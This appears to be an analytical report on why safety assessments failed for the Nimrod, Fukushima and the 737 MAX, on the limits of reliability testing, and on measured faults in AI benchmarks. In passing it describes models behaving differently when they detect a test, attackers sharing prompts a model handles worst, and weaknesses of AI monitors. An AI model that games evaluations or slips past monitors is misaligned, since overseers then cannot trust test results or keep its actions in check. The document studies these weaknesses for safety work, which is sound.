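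The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had known since 2006 that water reaching the plant's ground level could cut off all power. It accepted Tepco's plans for gradual improvement and didn't set a deadline. Tepco gave it the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and depended on the industry for much of its technical knowledge, so it was badly placed to insist on faster improvements.

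The Japanese parliament's own inquiry published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a "profoundly man-made disaster" that people could and should have foreseen, according to International Business Times' *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report gave a similar explanation, saying that operators, regulators and the government had all assumed Japanese plants were so safe that an accident of this size was unthinkable. This assumption resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

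It is less clear that Tepco should have known the 15.7-metre wave would come. Seismologists disagreed about the 2002 forecast, and a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives in 2019, partly because it did not consider the forecast reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant. The real earthquake was also much larger than the one in the calculation. But a safety assessment has to account for doubtful forecasts too, especially when the potential harm is very large. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, even a 10% chance that the forecast was right would have dominated the estimated risk of flooding. Moving some generators and switchboards uphill would have cost far less than closing the plant, so Tepco did not have to be certain of the forecast to justify it.

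### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on its tail. Boeing had added MCAS because the 737 MAX's engines, which are larger than those on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle.

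MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time to measure this angle, called the angle of attack. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), later reviewed the design and listed dependence on a single sensor as the first safety issue. The second was that MCAS could keep repeating its command, and the third was how far it could move the stabilizer.

Boeing's assessment had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. For normal flight, Boeing rated this hazard "major", the second lowest of four levels, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, describes a major hazard as one that might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft. The rating determines how much protection the design needs. The FAA's principle is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe,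 so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

Boeing justified the rating by assuming that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. They would notice the stabilizer moving, pull the nose back up or reverse the movement, and follow a procedure they had memorised if it continued. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allowed one second to recognise a failure and three seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the effect of a false activation seemed small:

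0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

On the accident flights, MCAS first moved the stabilizer for 10 and 9 seconds, or about two and a half degrees at the same rate. When the pilots moved the stabilizer back, MCAS waited five seconds and started again. On the Lion Air flight, it did this more than 20 times in about six minutes, until the crew no longer fully countered it.

Boeing had checked its rating with pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabilizer's movement, not the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real failure, the sensor's false reading also makes the control column shake to warn that the aircraft is about to stall, and triggers warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the accidents had to work out which of several procedures to follow during these alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how the alerts would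 affect the pilots' response. An AI developer depends on a similar side-claim when it assumes that its test tasks resemble real attacks.

There was evidence that four seconds was too short. An international panel set up by the FAA could find no study that supported the figure (Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). Three of the four seconds came from 1960s guidance, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly. FAA studies had found that private pilots may take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A 2013 NASA study found that airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event. The US House of Representatives' transport committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in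 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

The assumption had some basis, since some crews could recover, but Boeing needed a much stronger claim. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same failure, cut power to the stabilizer motor with two switches and landed safely. The captain restored power once, but had to cut it again when the problem returned. After the first crash, the FAA told pilots to use the switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew appears to have switched the motor off and then on again shortly before its own crash, while still struggling to hold up the nose. Turning the stabilizer's wheel by hand becomes harder at high speed, and Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that force.

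The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that "the crews did not react" as assumed in the two 737 MAX accidents. The NTSB also pointed out that Boeing had taken its assumptions from FAA rules and guidance, and used them on all its models. The error was therefore partly in the FAA's rules and guidance, and a reviewer who checked only whether Boeing had followed them would have approved the assessment.

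Boeing's calculations also deserved more scrutiny. For certain other flight conditions, Boeing rated an MCAS failure "hazardous", which limited its probability to 1 in 10 million. Boeing met the limit by multiplying the probability of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so MCAS itself could fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, and that using it this way was not standard practice. Boeing also tested how the aircraft handles when the stabilizer is out of position, using three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second. At MCAS's higher rate, the stabilizer would have moved 0.81 degrees instead of 0.6.

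### Delegated certification

The FAA delegates some of its checks to the manufacturer's employees, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether the design meets the rules. Most aviation authorities do something similar, because the manufacturer has far more specialists than any regulator could hire. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office had two technical staff on each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work.

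At the start of the 737 MAX project, the FAA delegated about 40% of the certification plans to Boeing. It delegated more as the work went on, including the safety documents about MCAS, which it had first kept. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who were acting for the regulator. Company procedures required these employees to try to resolve questions internally before taking them to the FAA's experts.

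The FAA's remaining staff would have struggled to notice the problem anyway. Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed turns and decided in March 2016 to extend it to low speeds, where it could act much more aggressively. After pilots tried the new version in the simulator, Boeing concluded that the hazard rating need not change. It did not add the extension to some of the certification documents. The description of MCAS was scattered over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, which left out the important assumptions and arrived too late to influence the design. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft of the pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed did not fully know what the system could do.

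The certification rules were another reason the sensor was overlooked. The FAA treated the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967, so the manufacturer had to examine only each change and the areas the change affected. MCAS was a change that relied on the angle-of-attack sensors but did not affect them, and the sensors themselves were the same as before. The rules therefore did not require anyone to check whether sensors that had been good enough for their old job were also good enough for a system that could push the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the rule. Developers of AI products face a similar gap when they connect an already approved model to new tools.

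The clearest failure was that the FAA delegated the assessment of MCAS before it understood what the system did, so it had no way to judge whether delegating was safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved and informed. It also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules for deciding whether the aircraft needed a new certificate. Its members believed that more FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design. That is plausible but can't be tested, and the FAA's engineers might have accepted the four-second assumption because it came from their own guidance.

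### Argument, facts and organisation

The three assessments failed in different places, which matters for deciding what kind of reviewer could have caught the mistake.

| Accident | Error in the argument | Error in the facts | Error in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | The conclusion did not follow, because many hazards were still open | The fire was likelier than "improbable" | Each of three organisations relied on the others to check |
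| Fukushima | A short record of earthquakes served as an upper limit | The largest wave was over 15 metres, not about 6 | Tepco postponed action and the regulator did not insist |
| 737 MAX | The test of pilots' reactions left out the alerts | Pilots often needed more than four seconds | The FAA delegated the review of a system it did not understand |

A careful outsider could have rejected the Nimrod's safety case without knowing anything about aircraft. Rejecting Fukushima's assessment would have required knowing about the disputed earthquake forecast, because the calculation behind the 6-metre tsunami estimate was consistent with its own assumptions. Rejecting the 737 MAX's would have required a reviewer willing to question an assumption the regulator had endorsed. A list of fallacies like Greenwell and colleagues' would help reviewers with the Nimrod case and perhaps with Fukushima's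 short earthquake record, but they couldn't use it to check how long pilots take to react, as the 737 MAX assessment required.

The organisational errors explain why the other two kinds went uncorrected. In each case somebody had the evidence or could easily have obtained it. BAE Systems knew how many hazards were still open, Tepco had calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres, and Boeing knew that a pilot had responded slowly in the simulator. The people responsible for checking the assessments received this information late or never. It is therefore risky to treat a regulator's approval as independent confirmation of a developer's argument, because the regulator may see only the evidence the developer chose to pass on.

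The reviewers also tended to share the false assumption. Everyone working on the Nimrod believed in its 30-year record, and the FAA and Boeing assumed the same pilot reaction times. Another reviewer with the same belief would have added little. AI developers and their evaluators made a comparable mistake when they assumed that a test environment was isolated from the internet.

### What accidents cannot show

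We can't estimate from these three cases how often safety assessments are wrong. Investigators studied them because the systems failed, and an unsound assessment makes failure more likely, so assessments that precede accidents are a heavily biased sample.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 safety assessments, and that a system with an unsound one has a 1 in 100 chance of a major accident, against 1 in 10,000 for a system with a sound one. The share of accidents that follow an unsound assessment is then high whether such assessments are rare or common:

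| Unsound assessments | Expected accidents after an unsound one | Expected accidents after a sound one | Share of accidents that follow an unsound one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 1 | 0.09 | 92% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 9 | 0.01 | 99.9% |

The Nimrod, Fukushima and 737 MAX inquiries are almost no help in telling a field where 10% of assessments are unsound from one where 90% are. Three accident inquiries would all find unsound assessments about 77% of the time in the first field and nearly always in the second. The total number of accidents would differ between the fields, but to learn anything from it we would need to know P(X|¬A), the probability of an accident when the assessment is unsound. That was already the hardest quantity to estimate in Ord and colleagues' formula.

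Hindsight makes the sample even more misleading. Haddon-Cave knew which of the Nimrod's many hazards to examine, while the engineers had to divide their attention among all of them. A determined investigator would probably also find unread reports, outdated documents and commercial pressure at organisations that have never had an accident. To learn whether these problems cause disasters, researchers would have to apply the same effort, with the same access, to investigating similar systems that did not fail.

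One of the few available comparisons is with the Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its owner had built it on ground nearly 15 metres high, and its reactors shut down safely. This supports the view that the assumed wave height made the difference, since both plants had the same kind of reactor and the same regulator.

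Boeing used the same assumptions about how pilots would react on all its models, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that airliners had averaged only one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Many aircraft with the same flaw in their assessments have therefore flown safely. Perhaps pilots usually react in time, or those aircraft rarely need them to. Looking only at the two 737 MAX crashes would lead someone to overestimate how dangerous the assumptions are on their own.

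Accidents can still show that an error is possible, which is useful when a developer claims that its procedures rule it out. Three organisations handled the Nimrod's flawed safety case, and none of them stopped it. But if no accident has yet exposed a certain kind of error in an AI safety case, we can't conclude that the error is impossible, because it may be rare or the systems may not have been in use long enough for it to matter.

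## What protects aviation and nuclear power when an assessment is wrong, and how much of it AI has

Airlines have very few accidents, even though some of the safety assessments behind their aircraft are wrong. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

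These figures put an upper limit on the average danger of a flawed assessment. In Ord and colleagues' formula, the overall risk P(X) is at least P(X|¬A)P(¬A), the second term. If one flight in ten used an aircraft with an unsound safety assessment, and every fatal accident happened on those flights, the risk on each would still be only about 1 in 560,000. An unsound assessment of an airliner therefore seldom leads to disaster, and the reasons lie mostly outside the assessment.

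### Protections that still work when the assessment is wrong

Engineers protect against wrong assessments partly by building in margins. An airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the largest load its designers expect in service, so it should hold even if the true load is 40% higher than they calculated. The higher ground that protected the Onagawa nuclear plant from the 2011 tsunami was also a margin. Margins help when engineers get a number somewhat wrong, but much less when they leave out a hazard altogether.

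Redundancy also protects airliners, which have more engines than they need to stay in the air. If two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Regulators rely on calculations like this for claims that no test could support. But parts often fail together. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) points out that birds tend to flock, so a bird strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that regulators' reasoning about redundancy leads to imperfect predictions.

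Redundancy still protects passengers when the calculation is wrong. Suppose two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the calculation treats their failures as independent, which gives a 1 in 100 million chance that both fail. If the second part actually fails in 1 of every 100 cases in which the first does, the chance is 1 in a million. That is 100 times worse than calculated but still 100 times better than a single part. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) makes a similar point about backups designed by a separate team. Such a backup almost certainly makes a system more reliable, but nobody can say by how much, so it probably adds more to safety than to confidence in the safety case.

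Engineers can also limit what a complicated component is able to do. A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and coolant flow, and shuts the reactor down if any of them leaves its safe range. It doesn't need a detailed model of the core. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a device a guard. Because a guard is much simpler than the system it monitors, engineers can check it far more thoroughly.

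Finally, airlines and regulators learn from accidents and near misses, and pass on what they learn. Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, as described in Downer's 2017 review, studies how airlines do this with near misses. States that signed the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, must investigate and report on accidents, but IATA found that they had completed only 63% of the required reports for accidents between 2019 and 2023. The rate ranged from 81% in the former Soviet region to 19% in Africa.

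### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Testing alone can't explain the low accident rate, because no feasible amount of it could confirm such reliability in advance. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−np</sup> when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a system with rate p would pass them all only 5% of the time:

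e<sup>−np</sup> = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. Aviation regulators want each critical system to average more than a billion hours between failures. Showing that with the same confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single test unit. Downer quotes 114,000 years, but that is only one billion hours, which would give 63% confidence. The world's airlines would need about 31 years to fly three billion hours, assuming an average flight of two and a half hours.

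In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, because they require too much testing. They found the same problem with models that predict future reliability from how it has improved as programmers fix faults. Some engineers hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program. This assumes that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli found that no experiment could justify that assumption at the low failure rates such software requires.

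*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". This limit applies to what testers can show, and the software itself may be far more reliable.

The 3/p rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real uses involves a situation the tests never include, and the system always fails in it. The system could then pass a billion tests and still fail once in every 1,000 uses. Something like this happened to the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. Pressure tests did not reveal that its rectangular windows would cause cracks at their corners, and two of the aircraft were lost in 1953 and 1954.

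### Downer's explanation

In *Rational Accidents* (2023), John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, examines how airliners can be so reliable when nobody can prove it in advance. Regulators say they establish an aircraft's reliability by testing its parts and combining the results in a model. Downer argues that even the most rigorous assessment of this kind can contain hidden errors, because tests and models never match the world exactly.

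Regulators check whether an engine can survive a bird strike by firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. Experts still argue about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Such doubts hardly matter for most products. But as Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, each tenfold improvement in reliability requires engineers to anticipate conditions ten times rarer. At one failure in a billion hours, even a very unusual combination of events matters. By this reasoning, it should be impossible to predict such reliability accurately, yet airliners have mostly performed as well as regulators said they would.

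Downer argues that regulators rely mainly on how earlier aircraft performed, whatever their paperwork suggests. Manufacturers have refined one basic design for about 70 years. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, even though both promised large fuel savings. Each new airliner closely resembles earlier ones, so their safety record is good evidence of how safe it will be. Stable designs also make accidents worth studying, since a lesson about a particular arrangement of rivets is useful only while manufacturers keep using it.

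Downer supports this with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which broke with the standard design in its wings, materials, speed and altitude. It made about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash, in 2000. Its fatal accident rate was therefore about 70 times the average for 2012–2016. If Concorde had been as safe as those later aircraft, the chance of any fatal crash in 50,000 flights would have been only 1.4%. But older airliners also crashed more often, so the comparison is unfair to Concorde, and Downer chose his example knowing that it had crashed. The day before the accident, the same method would have given Concorde a fatal accident rate of zero.

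Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant objected that engineers care about what works, and that philosophical doubts about tests seldom stop them from building things that work. Downer agrees about most engineering, but replies that a claim of one failure in a billion hours is a claim to near certainty, so small doubts matter. The work on testing supports his reply.

A more serious problem is that small changes are hard to tell from large ones. Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composite materials as radical. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is. That answer makes his theory hard to test, because he can describe any successful aircraft as similar to its predecessors and any failure as too new. He acknowledges that regulators can't fully define a "light modification" either. The 737 MAX, which the FAA treated as a new version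 of an old design, shows the danger of misjudging the size of a change.

Better aircraft are also only part of the reason flying has become safer. Pilots, air traffic controllers and airports affect the accident rate too, and IATA reports that airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents in 2025. The overall rate therefore doesn't show how much safety stable designs have added. Still, Downer seems right in his central point that only a long record with similar aircraft provides enough evidence to support the reliability regulators demand.

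### Why nuclear power has less protection

Nuclear engineers have much less experience to draw on. Only about 400 commercial reactors were operating before the Fukushima accident, and they differ more from one another than airliners do. Even reactors of the same type vary because builders adapt them to local conditions, such as the risk of floods or earthquakes. To support a claim of one core melt per 100,000 reactor-years, 400 identical reactors would have to run for 750 years without a core melt. Downer concludes that nuclear regulators really do have to rely on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only claim to.

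This makes it more important to limit the damage when an assessment is wrong. When a core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. But an assessment that claims a very low risk can increase the harm if it is wrong, because people stop preparing for the accident. Early American studies examined the consequences of a major reactor accident. Downer argues that regulators largely stopped studying those consequences after the 1975 assessment found such accidents extremely unlikely. Evacuation plans dealt with small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the American regulator's fallout models reached only 50 miles.

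AI developers could make the same mistake by treating a low risk estimate as a reason to leave out monitoring or emergency plans. A safety case is more useful if it also includes a plan for what the developer will do when its main argument fails.

### Have safety cases reduced accidents?

Safety cases might themselves be one of the protections, since writing one may lead engineers to find and fix hazards. We can look for evidence of this in British offshore oil, where safety cases became compulsory in 1993, after the Piper Alpha disaster. No British platform has since had a disaster on that scale.

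That record is weaker evidence for safety cases than it seems. If a disaster as bad as Piper Alpha happened once every 25 years on average under the old rules, and safety cases made no difference, there would still be a 27% chance of going the following 33 years without another.

The industry also changed in other ways around the same time. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to HSE. New rules required emergency valves on pipelines to cut off the supply of oil and gas to a burning platform. After 167 deaths, operators probably took more care whatever the law required. A fair test would compare similar platforms with and without safety cases, but every platform had to have one. Using smaller accidents, which are more frequent and so easier to count, would not solve this problem.

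Airline audits are equally hard to evaluate. IATA reports that airlines on its audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audits may help, but airlines that pass them may also have newer aircraft or fly to better airports.

Safety cases may still be useful despite the lack of good evidence, but AI developers can't cite the offshore record as proof that writing them will make models safer. Developers have more reason to copy the physical and organisational protections of the older industries, since it is at least clear how a second engine or an emergency valve prevents harm.

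### How AI compares

AI developers lack some of aviation's most important protections, but have a few advantages that aircraft manufacturers would envy.

| Feature | Airliners | The most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | Small changes to a design about 70 years old | New versions every few months |
| Understanding | Established physics and written specifications | No settled theory of how a model will behave |
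| Tests | Slow and expensive | Cheap and easy to repeat, but a model may behave differently in them |
| Copies | Nearly identical, but they age and wear differently | Exactly identical |
| Records | Flight recorders and accident reports | Complete logs, if the developer runs the model |
| Introduction | Regulators certify the design before it carries passengers | Developers can release it in stages and withdraw it |
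| Worst harm | Usually limited to one aircraft and the people nearby | Possibly very widespread and impossible to reverse |

AI's clearest advantage is that developers can test a system far more often than an aircraft manufacturer could crash-test a plane. A developer can easily run the 3,000 trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and could often run the three million needed to show a rate below 1 in a million.

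The advantage shrinks when very many people use the model. Suppose people use it N times a year, and the developer wants to show that it will average less than one serious failure a year. Showing that the failure rate is below 1/N takes about 3N trials without a failure, which is three years' worth of use, however large N is. If the developer plans to replace the model after six months and wants less than one failure in that time, it still needs 18 months' worth of trials. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even a minor risk can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale.

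AI trials are also harder to make realistic. Attackers look for the prompts that a model handles worst and share them, whereas bird strikes on an engine are accidental. The model may also detect that it is being tested.

Identical copies of an AI model share the same faults, so one fix can reach every user of a model that the developer hosts. But a successful attack also works on every copy. Using a second copy to check the first therefore adds much less protection than a second engine adds to an aircraft.

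Logs could make AI incidents easier to investigate than plane crashes because they record exactly what a user typed and how the model replied, while aircraft investigators may have to search the seabed for a flight recorder. Developers lose this advantage when people download a model and run it themselves. Even a complete log is of little use if nobody recognises the harmful exchange in it. AI has no international counterpart to the Chicago Convention, so a developer may learn from its own near misses without its competitors hearing of them.

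Staged release works best for problems that occur often. Suppose that a full release would lead to one serious attack a year on average. If the developer first gives the model to 1% of its users for a month, the chance of seeing such an attack is only about 1 in 1,200. The trial might reveal smaller warning signs, but the developer would learn almost nothing about the risk of a serious attack from a month without one.

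The pace of change in AI is a greater weakness. In Downer's account, aviation became safe because engineers kept a design long enough to learn its rare faults. AI developers usually replace a model long before they could learn its rare faults. Some lessons carry over, since a new model often resembles the previous one and developers can reuse their tests and monitors. But without a theory of how training shapes behaviour, nobody can say which lessons still apply.

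Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, adds that the hazards of AI systems are very hard to analyse because the systems lack a full specification and their reasoning is opaque. Adelard considers assuring a system that keeps learning while in use infeasible in most cases, because engineers would have to show that every possible change is safe. A developer that replaces its model every few months avoids this problem, but has to redo much of the assurance work each time.

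### Bloomfield and Rushby's view

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades on safety-critical computing, divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the system's surroundings, decide what it must do, look for hazards, set safety requirements and check that those requirements cover the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, build it, verify that it meets the specification and put everything together in a safety case.

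AI developers find it hard to tell which hazards matter, because a general-purpose model is used in many settings. They also can't verify the model as they would ordinary software, because nobody understands in detail how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that current AI tests, including attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour, give only "very low confidence".

They write that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that it met its requirements, and that the problem was always in the requirements themselves, as with the 737 MAX's reliance on one sensor. This is plausible for flight software but too broad for aircraft as a whole. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and Downer reports that workers had apparently left out the bolts. The software record matters for AI because developers could still overlook a hazard that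 nobody had thought to check for, even if researchers learned to read a model's inner workings perfectly.

They advise relying less on the model and more on the safeguards around it. Engineers should add guards and separately developed backups, and plan how to detect an error, limit the harm and recover. Whoever decides to release a model should ask how much damage it could do before anyone noticed that the decision was wrong, and whether they could undo that damage. Most of this advice aims to lower P(X|¬A), the risk if the safety argument is unsound.

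Bloomfield and Rushby complained that none of the company or government frameworks they examined mentioned guards or defence in depth. That criticism is now partly out of date, since OpenAI's November 2026 account describes sandboxes and monitors around its models. But a good guard is harder to build for an AI model than for a reactor. A reactor's guard can compare the pressure with a fixed limit, while no simple measurement shows whether a request to find flaws in a program comes from its owner or an attacker. The monitor is also often another AI model with its own unknown weaknesses. Guards are more promising for narrow uses, such as payments, where a program can block any amount above a set limit.

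The comparison favours AI for frequent, limited harms, such as bad advice or a leaked document. Developers can test for these cheaply, see them in the logs and correct them within days, faster than an airline could modify its fleet. The comparison doesn't favour AI for rare catastrophes. Aviation learned from crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people, and the industry survived to apply the lessons. Developers can't learn the same way from an attack that kills millions, and they can't recall a model once somebody has stolen it. For harms like these, they have no long record showing that unsound safety arguments are usually harmless, and no well-tested barriers to prevent harm when an argument is unsound.

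## Measured errors in the tests that AI safety cases rely on

AI developers have no long operating record, so their safety cases depend heavily on tests. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, while answers leaked into the training data make it look more capable. The first error is the dangerous one for an inability argument. As an invented example, suppose a developer may release a model if it solves fewer than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If the tests for 30% of the tasks reject correct solutions, a model able to solve 25% of the tasks would score only about 17.5%, and the developer could release it.

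Leaked answers usually lead the developer to add safeguards the model doesn't need. But if the developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one, an inflated score for the old model can hide a real increase in danger. And when a test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, leaked questions can make the model look safer than it is.

### Faulty test questions

The largest published audits examine benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on two sets of programming tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI corrected its own mathematics benchmark in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI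 agent to look for faults in 168 benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the auditors checked | Share with faults | Effect on scores | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because a model often failed them | 59.4% | Too low, though leaked solutions raised them | OpenAI |
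| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks | 27.4% or 34.1%, depending on the reviewers | Both directions | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath | 350 problems | 42% | Too low | Epoch AI |
| 168 benchmarks in nine fields | 34,285 tasks | 25.7% | Too low where the auditors recalculated them | Wang and colleagues |
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | 998 answers that most models disputed | 23.8% | Not measured | Berriche and colleagues |

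SWE-bench and FrontierMath measure general ability, so their error rates are only a rough guide to the error rates of tests in a safety case. However, these rates do show how many faults can remain in a test after careful checking.

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real bug reports in open-source software. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. For the later audit, OpenAI took the 138 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each. In 35.5% of these, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features nobody had asked for.

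OpenAI audited only 138 problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16% of the 500, and the 362 that nobody audited may contain more. This selection also made the audit likely to find tests that were too strict. It would include few tests that accept wrong solutions, because models usually pass those. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has the same limitation, because it examines 150 attempts that benchmarks had scored as failures and no passes. These audits therefore can't show whether tests understate ability more often than they overstate it.

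OpenAI also found leaked answers. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and for one of them its reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which described the required change. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Some of the best score at the time, 80.9%, therefore came from memory. That score was close to the roughly 84% that a model would get by solving all the sound problems and none of the 82 flawed ones.

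OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI had AI agents investigate these under a researcher's supervision, and separately had five engineers review each one. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI therefore estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

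Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, although only 66% to 73% were sound by the two counts, so at least 8 to 14 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of those have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers thought was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

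FrontierMath shows how badly a test's makers can misjudge its error rate. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and Epoch AI first estimated that 7% had errors. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The following month, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set and six times the first estimate. Errors in an answer key nearly always lower scores, because a correct solution gets no credit and a wrong one is unlikely to match the key.

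After the corrections, all models' scores rose but their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Someone choosing the best model for mathematics would have lost little by using the faulty version. An inability argument is more vulnerable to such errors, since it depends on whether the score itself falls below a limit.

### Audits of safety tests

Wang and colleagues found major faults in 42.2% of 3,900 safety and alignment tasks in 22 benchmarks, the largest share of any field they audited. The share in mathematics was 13.2%. About half of the faults in safety benchmarks were in the grading, such as an unreliable AI judge. Some safety benchmarks measure hacking ability and others measure harmful behaviour, so the faults could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

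The auditing agent makes mistakes too. When people checked 56 of the major faults it had reported, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the lower figure applied to the safety benchmarks, the share of tasks with a major fault would fall from 42% to about 31%, or to somewhat above 31% because many tasks had several reported faults. But the 56 faults came from 12 widely used benchmarks, and the agent may be less accurate on safety tests, where grading takes more judgement. It also missed 7 of the 21 faults that one benchmark's maintainers had independently decided to fix. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a small case study of five safety benchmarks, describes five kinds of mistake that can occur in an audit's own code without showing in the published numbers.

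Berriche and colleagues' results are closer to the cyber example. They ran ten models on the eight benchmarks and found 15 kinds of fault, many in the software that puts the questions to the models and reads their answers. One benchmark cut off each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins with reasoning that contains line breaks, so the benchmark recorded blank answers. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points.

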